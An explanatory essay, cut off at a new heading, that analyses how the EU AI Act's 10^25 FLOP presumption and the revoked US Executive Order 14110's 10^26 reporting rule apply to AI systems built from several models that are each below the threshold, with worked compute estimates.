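# Training-compute thresholds and AI systems built from several smaller models

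## Training compute, thresholds and systems built from several models

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law presumes an AI model risky or places duties on its developer. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets one at 10^26, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked. Each threshold applies to a single model, but many AI products run on several models at once, and a developer can also make one model out of others. If every model that went into such a product was below the threshold, whether the threshold covers the product depends on what counts as training compute and what counts as a model.

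### What training compute measures

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed pattern of calculations that uses them, called its architecture. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Each arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

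That total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper on how regulators should use such limits, gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running for a week, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, one chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is why developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

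Most training compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, the long run over a broad mass of text that gives a model its general abilities. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, more selective body of data to adapt it to a task or a style of answering. According to Heim and Koessler, fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training, which is one of their reasons for proposing to leave it out of the count. The AI Act includes it. The choice matters more than it used to, because *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute budget for its reasoning model R1 after pre-training.

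Once people start using the model, it performs inference, which means it takes a prompt and produces an answer, normally with its parameters fixed. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in a training run. Across hundreds of millions of users, inference compute can exceed training compute many times over, but it is not training compute.

### Estimating it

For most language models two numbers are enough for a usable estimate:

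C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. The formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission reads the Act. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this "forward pass" takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. The "backward pass", which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP.

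Take a model with 100 billion parameters and a training run of 10 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 60% of the EU's threshold.

Erben and colleagues checked the approximation on Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 given by a detailed calculation that also allows for the extra work that long passages of text require. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, P should include only the active parameters.

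A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually achieved. Suppose 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, run at 40% of their peak. They would perform 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second and reach 6 × 10^24 FLOP in about 35 days. The Commission accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. If the true figure in this example were 30% higher, it would be 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the 10^25 threshold.

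### Why legislators chose it

The main reason is that training compute correlates with a model's abilities. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which more compute, spent on more parameters and more data, gives lower loss. Loss is a measure of the error in a model's predictions. Ability at practical tasks tends to improve as loss falls, though much less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article by Pistillo and colleagues, notes that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored near zero on an arithmetic test, and that scores then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.

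Developers can also work out training compute from records of parameters, tokens and chip-hours, whereas benchmarks of ability go out of date and estimates of risk involve a good deal of judgement. The Commission gives this as a reason for using compute to help decide which models are "general-purpose", the AI Act's term for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Compute combines the size of the model and the size of the data in a single figure, so the rule needs one threshold instead of two. Outsiders can partly check the figure, because a cloud company can see how much computing a customer used without seeing the model.

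Developers also know a model's approximate training compute before the model exists, because a large run costs millions of dollars and they settle the size of the model and dataset before starting it. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that a model will cross the threshold. By contrast, developers can't test a model's capabilities until there is a model to test.

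The remaining advantage of a high compute threshold is that reaching it is expensive, so it exempts most universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in rented chips and 10^26 about $70 million, using optimistic price assumptions and excluding staff and earlier experiments. The threshold will exempt fewer developers as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

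Training compute is only loosely related to risk, and its defenders do not claim that it measures danger. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so a very large model may turn out to be harmless. Small models can also be dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues cite MegaSyn, a drug-design program that produced tens of thousands of toxic candidates in under six hours once researchers set it to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them.

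For this reason Heim and Koessler want the threshold to be only an "initial filter". Crossing it should trigger relatively light duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model, and the test results should then determine which safeguards the developer has to adopt. They compare it to the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a platform with 45 million monthly users has to assess the risks it creates, although having that many users is not presumed to be harmful in itself. Pistillo and colleagues take much the same view and call the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

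The filter view seems right, but it has an awkward consequence for systems built from several models. A filter can afford to catch too much, because the tests that follow will clear the harmless models. It is much less forgiving when it catches too little. If a model stays below the line, the duty to test it never arises, and there is no later stage at which the mistake would come to light unless the law provides another way in. (The AI Act does: the Commission can designate a model on other criteria.)

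Heim and Koessler also argue that the threshold is hard to evade, since a developer who cuts a model's training compute will generally get a less capable model. This is convincing for a single model with a given architecture and training method. But a developer could instead divide a large compute budget among three models. Each would be weaker than a single model trained with the whole budget, and we would need empirical evidence to know whether the three together make up the difference.

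### Models and systems

People use AI models as part of systems. A system is a model together with the software around it, such as a chat window, a search tool or a program that decides what to send to the model and what to do with the answer. Heim and Koessler note that there is no commonly accepted boundary between a model and a system. They count the weights and source code as the model and everything else, including calls to other models, as part of the system. The AI Act's recitals draw a similar distinction, in which a model is an essential component of a system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one.

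A composite system is one whose answers or actions depend on two or more separately trained models. If the boundary between model and system lies where Heim and Koessler put it, a program that consults three models is a single system containing three models, each with its own training compute. Adding the three figures together is called aggregation, and a threshold for models does not obviously require it.

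### Three models below the line

Suppose three developers each train a model from scratch. The models, A, B and C, each have 100 billion parameters and are trained on 10 trillion tokens, so each takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. They share no earlier model, so adding their compute counts nothing twice. In the version for the US threshold, each model uses ten times as much compute, for example by having 400 billion parameters and training on 25 trillion tokens.

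| | EU version | US version |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of A, of B and of C | 6 × 10^24 each | 6 × 10^25 each |
| Sum of the three | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 |

Each is a sub-threshold model, meaning that its own counted compute is below the limit of the law in question. Their combined compute exceeds the limit in both versions. If one developer had used all of that compute to train a single model, for example one with 100 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens in the EU version, that model would have been well over the limit.

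There are several ways to put A, B and C, or models like them, to joint use.

A company writes a program that sends each question to whichever of the three models is likely to answer it best, or sends it to all three and picks the best reply. The models could also divide a longer job, with A planning, B writing code and C checking it. The weights don't change, so the extra computation is all inference, at about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token a model processes.

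Weight merging combines the parameters of several models into one new model. The simplest method averages the three models' values for each parameter, which takes roughly 3 × 10^11 operations for 100 billion parameters. That is a twenty-trillionth of the computation used to train A alone. Almost all of the computation behind the merged model took place before the merge.

**Models fine-tuned in turn.** One company releases A, a second fine-tunes it on legal documents and a third fine-tunes the result on tax cases. The AI Act literature calls the later companies downstream modifiers. Each adds a little training to all that came before. Fine-tuning all of A's parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1% of the original run. For the total to pass 10^25 FLOP, the later companies would have to add 4 × 10^24 between them, or almost 7 trillion tokens of fine-tuning.

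In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Suppose models A, B and C together write a trillion tokens of text, and a student with 10 billion parameters is trained on it. Writing the text takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP of inference, and training the student takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Both figures are small beside the 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teachers, though the student's abilities may depend heavily on that earlier training.

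The three models' training compute adds up to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP whether one program calls them, someone merges them or all three serve as teachers. The cases differ in whether they produce a new model and how much of the earlier compute counts toward it. A program that only calls A, B and C produces no new model, and the only new computation is inference. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the inference stage, finds that every existing threshold regime it compares uses training compute as its trigger and that none attaches a duty to inference. The composite system could therefore come within a threshold only through the training compute of its parts. The remaining question is whether any law applies to the combined 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP or only to each model's 6 × 10^24.

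## The EU AI Act's 10^25 presumption

Under the EU's AI Act, a regulator would almost certainly compare A, B and C with the 10^25 threshold separately rather than add their training compute together. Each model's 6 × 10^24 is below the threshold, although their sum of 1.8 × 10^25 is above it. The Act has no explicit rule against adding the figures, but separate comparison follows from the wording of the threshold and from the Act's distinction between models and systems. The argument is strong for a program that calls three finished models, and weakens as the models become harder to tell apart.

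### How a model enters the class

The Act's heaviest duties for model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic risk models for short). The Act defines a systemic risk as one that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Such a risk can spread through the products that other companies build on the models.

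Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a model as belonging to the class if it decides, having regard to the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the official wording with amendments up to 27 July 2026.

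The 10^25 threshold is part of the capabilities route. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Compute therefore serves as evidence of those capabilities, and a developer can dispute the presumption. A model below the threshold could also have high-impact capabilities, and would then meet the condition in Article 51 without the presumption.

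The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer who departs from them should expect the Commission to object.

On the Commission's reading, the capabilities route currently has very little effect below 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 calls for an evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", which the Commission is supposed to specify in delegated acts, secondary rules that it can adopt without passing a new law. Until it does, the Commission recognises only training compute as a reason a developer must notify it of a newly trained model. If a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP matched the best in the world, its developer would immediately have all the duties of the class but would not have to notify anyone.

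### What classification adds

Providers of A, B and C already have some duties, because all three are general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63) requires such a model to display generality, perform a wide range of tasks competently, and be suitable for integration into a variety of downstream systems. The Commission's indicative test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Each of the three models was trained with sixty times that much compute.

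Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces Articles 53 and 55 of the consolidated Act, which set out the duties of providers. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

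The provider of a systemic risk model must also evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

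The Act therefore still covers a system made of A, B and C, but the second set of duties does not apply to it. Article 55 does not require anyone to run adversarial tests on any of the three models, so it does not require them for the combined system either.

Other rules may apply to the composite because of how it is used. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* contrasts systemic risk models, which the Act assesses by capability and impact, with high-risk systems, which it classifies by intended purpose, such as credit scoring or education. A credit-scoring program that calls A, B and C could be a high-risk system, as could one that calls a single tiny model. The high-risk rules would not cover a general assistant that had become very capable by combining models.

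### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. In the notification, providers state that estimate to two significant figures, for instance 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe their method. They submit the notification through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission web page that accompanies the guidelines.

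If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider doesn't have to submit anything but should keep monitoring the total for as long as the model is in use, because further training could push it over. A company planning to use 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train one model would therefore notify the Commission before starting. The developers of A, B and C would each record an estimate of 6 × 10^24 FLOP and proceed without notifying the Commission.

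A provider that notifies the Commission can argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The natural argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider can support this with benchmark results or, if the model does not exist yet, with forecasts from scaling analyses. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk. In its view, a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk, and the provider should use them to meet its duties under Article 55.

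The duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the facts change substantially. If a provider never notifies the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider.

A provider has reason to use this procedure only if its model exceeds the threshold. If the threshold misses a dangerous model or composite system, the Commission has to notice the mistake before it can be corrected, perhaps after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

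### What goes into the count

Recital 111 explains the word "cumulative" in Article 51. Recitals are the explanatory statements at the start of an EU law, and they help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. According to recital 111, the cumulative amount covers the computation used in any work meant to make the model more capable before deployment. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

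In Annex A.1 of the guidelines, the European Commission makes this a general rule, asking providers to count all compute that has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, especially any compute that directly contributes to updating its parameters. The count for a model like A might look as follows, with invented amounts for everything except pre-training.

| Activity | Compute in FLOP | Counted? |
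|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Exploratory runs that taught the engineers better methods | 3 × 10^23 | No |
| Safety tests and benchmarks | 2 × 10^22 | No |
| **Counted total** | **7.5 × 10^24** | |

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a score for each attempt determines how its parameters change. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning together make up 20% of the total here, about the share that Erben and colleagues reported for DeepSeek's R1. To take A over the threshold, its developer would have to raise the 1.5 × 10^24 in the second row to more than 4 × 10^24, at which point it would be 40% of all the compute spent on the model.

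The two excluded rows are tests and exploratory runs. Tests measure what a model can do without improving it. Exploratory runs improve the eventual model only through what the engineers learn from them, and the Commission doesn't count compute that contributes only in this way. It also doesn't count the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Operations at low numerical precision count the same as operations at high precision, so a developer can't reduce the figure by using a lower-precision number format.

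With the 30% margin of error, the true total here could be as high as 9.75 × 10^24, just below the threshold. If an estimate is above about 7.7 × 10^24, the true total could exceed the threshold even though the estimate is accurate enough for the Commission. The margin does not raise the statutory limit to 1.3 × 10^25.

### Why the three figures stay separate

Suppose a software company, the integrator, writes a program that sends each question to A, B or C. Its product exceeds 10^25 only if something in the Act counts the three training runs together.

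By contrast, the threshold provision, Article 51(2), applies the presumption to "a general-purpose AI model" based on the computation used for "its training". For A, that is the computation used to train A. To reach 1.8 × 10^25, we would have to read "its training" as including the training of two other models, with different parameters and developers.

In recital 111, "cumulative" refers to compute used across activities meant to improve "the model", again in the singular, so the total covers the stages of one model's development. B's pre-training was not intended to improve A and did not change any of A's parameters, so it does not count toward A's total. B's training does contribute to the capabilities of the integrator's product, but the recital does not describe the product.

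The Act also has a separate term for such a product, "general-purpose AI system", which Article 3(66) defines as an AI system that is based on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of other systems. The integrator's program fits that definition well enough. Article 2, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also distinguishes companies that place AI systems on the market from companies that place general-purpose AI models on it. The legislators could have used the word "system" in Article 51, but they did not.

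Under recital 97, the rules for general-purpose AI models, including those with systemic risk, continue to apply to a model after someone builds it into a system. A company that builds its own model into its own product must meet the duties for models in addition to any duties for systems. Integration therefore does not change any model's classification. If C had been trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, it would be a systemic risk model before the integrator used it and would remain one inside the program, while A and B would stay outside the class. If all three models are below the threshold, recital 97 does not bring any of them into the class.

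Whoever owns the three models, each model's training compute of 6 × 10^24 FLOP is compared with the threshold separately. If three developers supply the EU market, each is the provider of its own model and the integrator is the provider of the system. If the integrator trained all three models itself, it is the provider of all three. If the developers have clearly excluded the EU market and the integrator brings the models in anyway, the European Commission would treat the integrator as the provider of each model.

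Many readers will see the second case as the troubling one, because one company could plan a project of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and split it in three. EU law has a general principle against abusing its rules, and a court might apply it to a company that split a model purely to avoid Article 55. But that motive would be hard to prove, because developers have ordinary engineering reasons for training several smaller models.

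The notification procedure supports the same reading, because a duty to notify within two weeks makes little sense if nobody can tell that it has begun. A developer knows its own compute budget in advance, but nobody knows the sum for A, B and C until an integrator chooses them, possibly years after the last training run ended. Even then, the integrator may never learn the three figures. The Commission accepts elsewhere in its guidelines that a company working with someone else's model may be unable to know or estimate that model's training compute.

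### Could the three count as one model?

The argument so far assumes that A, B and C are three models, but the Act never defines "AI model". Article 3(63) uses the term to define a general-purpose AI model and then describes what such a model can do. Suppose the integrator puts the three behind a single interface and sells them under one name, and customers send in text, get text back and build the product into their own software. The product shows generality, performs a wide range of tasks and fits into downstream systems, so it meets every part of the definition except, perhaps, being an "AI model".

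The European Commission's guidelines don't support this objection, even though they understand "model" in a broad sense. Section 2.2 adopts that sense because developers distil, compress and merge models in ways that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run and includes the same provider's later work on it, so that a provider can't present every update as a new model. A, B and C began with three separate pre-training runs, so on this approach they are three models.

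Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who combines the weights of several models into a new model should add up their training compute. A program that only calls A, B and C creates no new weights, so this rule doesn't cover it, and the guidelines have no other rule on joint use. One can't infer too much from the omission, because the guidelines aren't binding and concern models rather than systems. Still, they were an obvious place for such a rule if the Commission had wanted one.

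An intermediate case arises if the integrator adds a small network that chooses among A, B and C, and then trains all four together, adjusting the parameters of each to suit the others. The result would look much like a mixture-of-experts model, which engineers treat as a single model. A court could reasonably do the same. Joint training seems the most sensible place to draw the line, because after it no component is still the model that its developer released. A common brand name or a shared interface seems much too weak a test, because the number of models would then depend on marketing decisions.

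A defender of aggregation could instead appeal to the presumption's purpose, but that supports assessing what the system can do, not adding up its compute. The Court of Justice reads a provision in the light of its aims as well as its wording, and the aim here is to catch the most advanced capabilities. If A, B and C together matched the best single models, it would be odd for the Act not to cover them. But the scaling laws behind the presumption concern single models, so they give no reason to expect three models of 6 × 10^24 to perform like one of 1.8 × 10^25.

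### What designation could reach

Designation avoids the problem of summing compute because it has no minimum threshold for compute. The criteria for designation in Annex XIII, as adopted in 2024, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute, and the types of input and output. They also include benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The remaining criteria are the number of registered end users and the model's impact on the market, which the annex presumes to be high once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

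The reference to tools is the most promising basis for designating a model within a composite system. Take the version in which A plans a job, B writes the code and C checks it. B and C serve as tools for A, much as a search engine or a calculator would. The Commission could designate A on the ground that A's capabilities, with access to such tools, are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission's guidelines already treat tool use as relevant to a model's capabilities, advising providers who contest a classification to describe the tool use they expect.

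This would work fairly well if the integrator also developed A. Article 55 requires a provider to assess risks from the use of its systemic risk model, and the use of A includes its use alongside B and C. The AI Office could also supervise the product, since it oversees AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If someone else developed A, however, the duties would fall on that developer, who may never have heard of the integrator, and the integrator would have none of them.

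Attribution is also a problem. If the integrator could replace A with any of a dozen other planners and get the same results, it is hard to argue that the capabilities belong to A. The Commission could designate all twelve, but it would need a reasoned finding for each. In a system that sends every question to all three models and selects the best reply, no model has access to the others, and the system's abilities come from the selection. The selecting program may be a few lines of code or a small model far below the 10^23 indicator, and neither looks much like a general-purpose AI model.

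The Commission could use the reach criteria to designate the components of a very popular system, because Article 51 allows designation for equivalent impact as well as equivalent capabilities. The designation would be based on how many people depend on A, B and C, so the Commission would not have to show that the combination was unusually capable. That would make the designation easier to justify, but less related to the reason for worrying about composites.

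Designation also comes late. The threshold prompts a notification before pre-training begins, but a designated provider's duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. By then, people may have been using the system for months. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out the access the European Commission may require for an evaluation once a case is open. This can include source code, weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. In urgent cases the Commission can also order interim measures that keep a model off the market. Evaluators with this access might well learn how A behaves when it directs B and C. But the regulation deals throughout with general-purpose AI models and their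 providers, so it adds powers to investigate a model but does not let the Commission classify the composite.

### The threshold in late 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety and security and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that providers of systemic risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that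 in November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents.

All of this relies heavily on what companies declare about themselves. Uuk's newsletter covers an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the EU to develop the means to verify providers' claims, including those about compute. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. With so few staff, the office will struggle to check the figures for models near the threshold, and it seems unlikely to look for combinations of models that are each below it.

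The threshold may change. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission planned to brief member states that September. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, a summary of a November meeting with member states, mentions no change to the threshold, no delegated act and no designation. This is only weak evidence that no change is close, because the summary is short.

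A higher threshold would free single models just above 10^25 from the presumption, but it would also allow more composite systems to be built entirely from models below the threshold. At 10^26, the three larger models in the US version of the example would all fall below it. The Commission could make this change by itself, because Article 51(3) lets it amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators. It could not use the same power to apply the threshold to systems, because Article 51 classifies models. It could, however, add a benchmark that tests models together with their usual tools, which would give the capabilities route some practical use below the compute threshold.

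The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic risk models and keep it up to date, under a provision that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. News reports that the Commission "designated" ChatGPT refer to its designation as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. That designation does not affect how the AI Act classifies the models behind ChatGPT, as Uuk's newsletter #112 explains. No published decision has yet addressed whether the Commission would treat one model as another model's tool under Annex XIII.

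## The revoked US executive order's 10^26 reporting rule

The United States had its own federal compute threshold for less than fifteen months. It was ten times higher than the EU's and carried much lighter duties. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies whose models passed 10^26 operations. It did not require those companies to test their models or reduce any risk. Three models of 6 × 10^25 operations working together would not have triggered this reporting requirement, for reasons similar to those that apply in the EU. But unlike the AI Act, the order also had a hardware trigger, which might have brought the three models to the government's attention.

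### The definition and the triggers

The reporting duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". The order's official text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines such a model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts. It generally learns by self-supervision, predicting parts of the data from other parts without human labels. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security or public health and safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with these capabilities meets the definition even if its developer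 has added safeguards to stop users from exploiting them.

Compute appears nowhere in that definition. It comes in through section 4.2(b), in which Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for the models and clusters that companies had to report. Until the Secretary did so, three triggers applied:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
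- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

Because the rule covered "any model" above 10^26 operations, Commerce did not have to show that such a model was dangerous. But a model could meet every part of the definition and still not be reportable because its developer had used too little compute.

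A company developing a model above the threshold had to report its current and planned training activities, who owned and held the model's weights, and how it protected the training process and the weights from attack. It also had to report the results of red-team (adversarial) tests and what it had done in response. The duty began when a company showed an intent to develop such a model, so it could apply before training started. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

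### A, B and C at 6 × 10^25

In the US version of the example, models A, B and C are each trained with 60% of the compute that would trigger reporting. Any of them might still count as a dual-use foundation model, for example because it is good enough at finding software vulnerabilities, but under the interim triggers its developer would have had nothing to report.

The order's wording also makes it hard to treat A, B and C together as reportable. It defines an "AI system" as any software, hardware, application or tool that operates wholly or partly using AI. A program that sends questions to A, B and C easily fits that definition, but the reporting trigger refers to a "model".

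Unlike the AI Act, the order defines "AI model", which allows a counterargument. The term covers a component of an information system that uses AI techniques, such as machine learning, to produce outputs from inputs. If a company packaged A, B and C with a small program that chose among them and put the package inside a larger product, the package would arguably be such a component, and its parts together took 1.8 × 10^26 operations to train.

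I don't think the provision as a whole supports treating a bundle of models as a single model, because the trigger concerns the computing power used to train the model, and nobody trained the bundle. If every bundle were itself a model, the separate definition of a system would also be nearly redundant. The Secretary could have lowered the 10^26 figure or added other technical conditions, but only conditions "for models and computing clusters".

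Adding up the models' compute would not have closed every gap. Suppose that A consults a specialised model trained on protein sequences with 5 × 10^22 operations. Each model is below its own reporting threshold, and their total of 6.005 × 10^25 operations is below 10^26. Yet a general model that can choose, operate and explain a biological tool seems one of the likelier ways for either of them to help a non-expert make a weapon.

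### A rule about training runs

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing these models or planning to. That September it proposed a permanent reporting system. Under the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), American companies and individuals would notify BIS every quarter of any reportable activity, including activity planned for the next six months. BIS would then send them questions on the same subjects as the order, and they would have 30 days to answer. After reporting once, a company with nothing further to report would have to confirm that in each of the next seven quarters.

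BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters. The model threshold may not have applied to any company at first, since Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above 10^26 at the end of 2024 (*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, 2025).

The proposed trigger was "any AI model training run" of more than 10^26 operations. This was narrower than the order's test, which referred to a model and the computing power used to train it. BIS defined training, or a training run, as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including pre-training and fine-tuning. BIS did not specify whether successive stages of training were one process or several.

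Suppose a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. The developer would have had to report the training only if the two stages counted as a single run. The order's wording more naturally suggests counting the total, although Pistillo and Villalobos consider it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. BIS would have needed to settle this in a final rule. Otherwise a developer could have avoided reporting by stopping at 9 × 10^25, saving the weights and calling the rest of the training a new run.

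The proposal was much clearer about compute spread over several models. Pre-training A, B and C separately takes three runs of 6 × 10^25 operations each, whether three developers conduct them or one company conducts all three in the same quarter. The threshold applied to each run separately, and the proposal had no provision for adding a company's runs together. The packaging argument also fails here, because joining finished models is not a process by which a model learns from data. But a single run that adjusted all three models together and used more than 10^26 operations would probably have been reportable.

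BIS planned to cover biological models in a separate survey, so the proposed rule did not include the 10^23 trigger.

### What the hardware would have revealed

The cluster trigger applied regardless of which models a company trained. A cluster of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would have met it. At 40% of its peak, such a cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, which gives the following times.

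| Training on 100,000 chips | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 6 × 10^25 | 17 days |
| One model at the threshold | 10^26 | 29 days |
| A, B and C in succession | 1.8 × 10^26 | 52 days |
| One model with the same total | 1.8 × 10^26 | 52 days |

The government would have known where the hardware was and that its owner had enough of it to reach 10^26 operations in a month. The cluster report gave the hardware's speed but not the work done on it, so the government could not have used the report to tell the last two rows apart.

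Under the proposed rule, a report about a cluster could have led BIS to the models. After any notification, even one about hardware alone, BIS would have asked about "any ongoing or planned activities" related to dual-use foundation models, and the rule's definition of those models had no minimum compute. A cluster owner who had trained models A, B and C might have had to describe all three and supply their test results, if each was capable enough to meet the definition. The preamble counts against this reading, because BIS stated there that it intended to cover models that met the technical conditions. Even on the wider reading, BIS would have received information about each model separately. Its list of topics was open-ended, so it could have asked how the models performed together, but it would have had to raise the question itself.

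A developer could also have stayed below the cluster trigger by using 50,000 of the same chips, which would take about 35 days to train each model and about 104 days to train all three. A developer who rented the hardware would probably not have "possessed" it, so the cloud company would have had to report the cluster. BIS proposed to drop the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, so that a company could not avoid the trigger by using two linked sites. But it also proposed to raise the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some clusters.

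The order also directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. A model met the interim test only if it was trained on a large cluster and used more than 10^26 operations, so a foreign customer could have trained A, B and C one after another on a reportable cluster without any of them meeting the test.

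### Revocation and the AI Diffusion Framework

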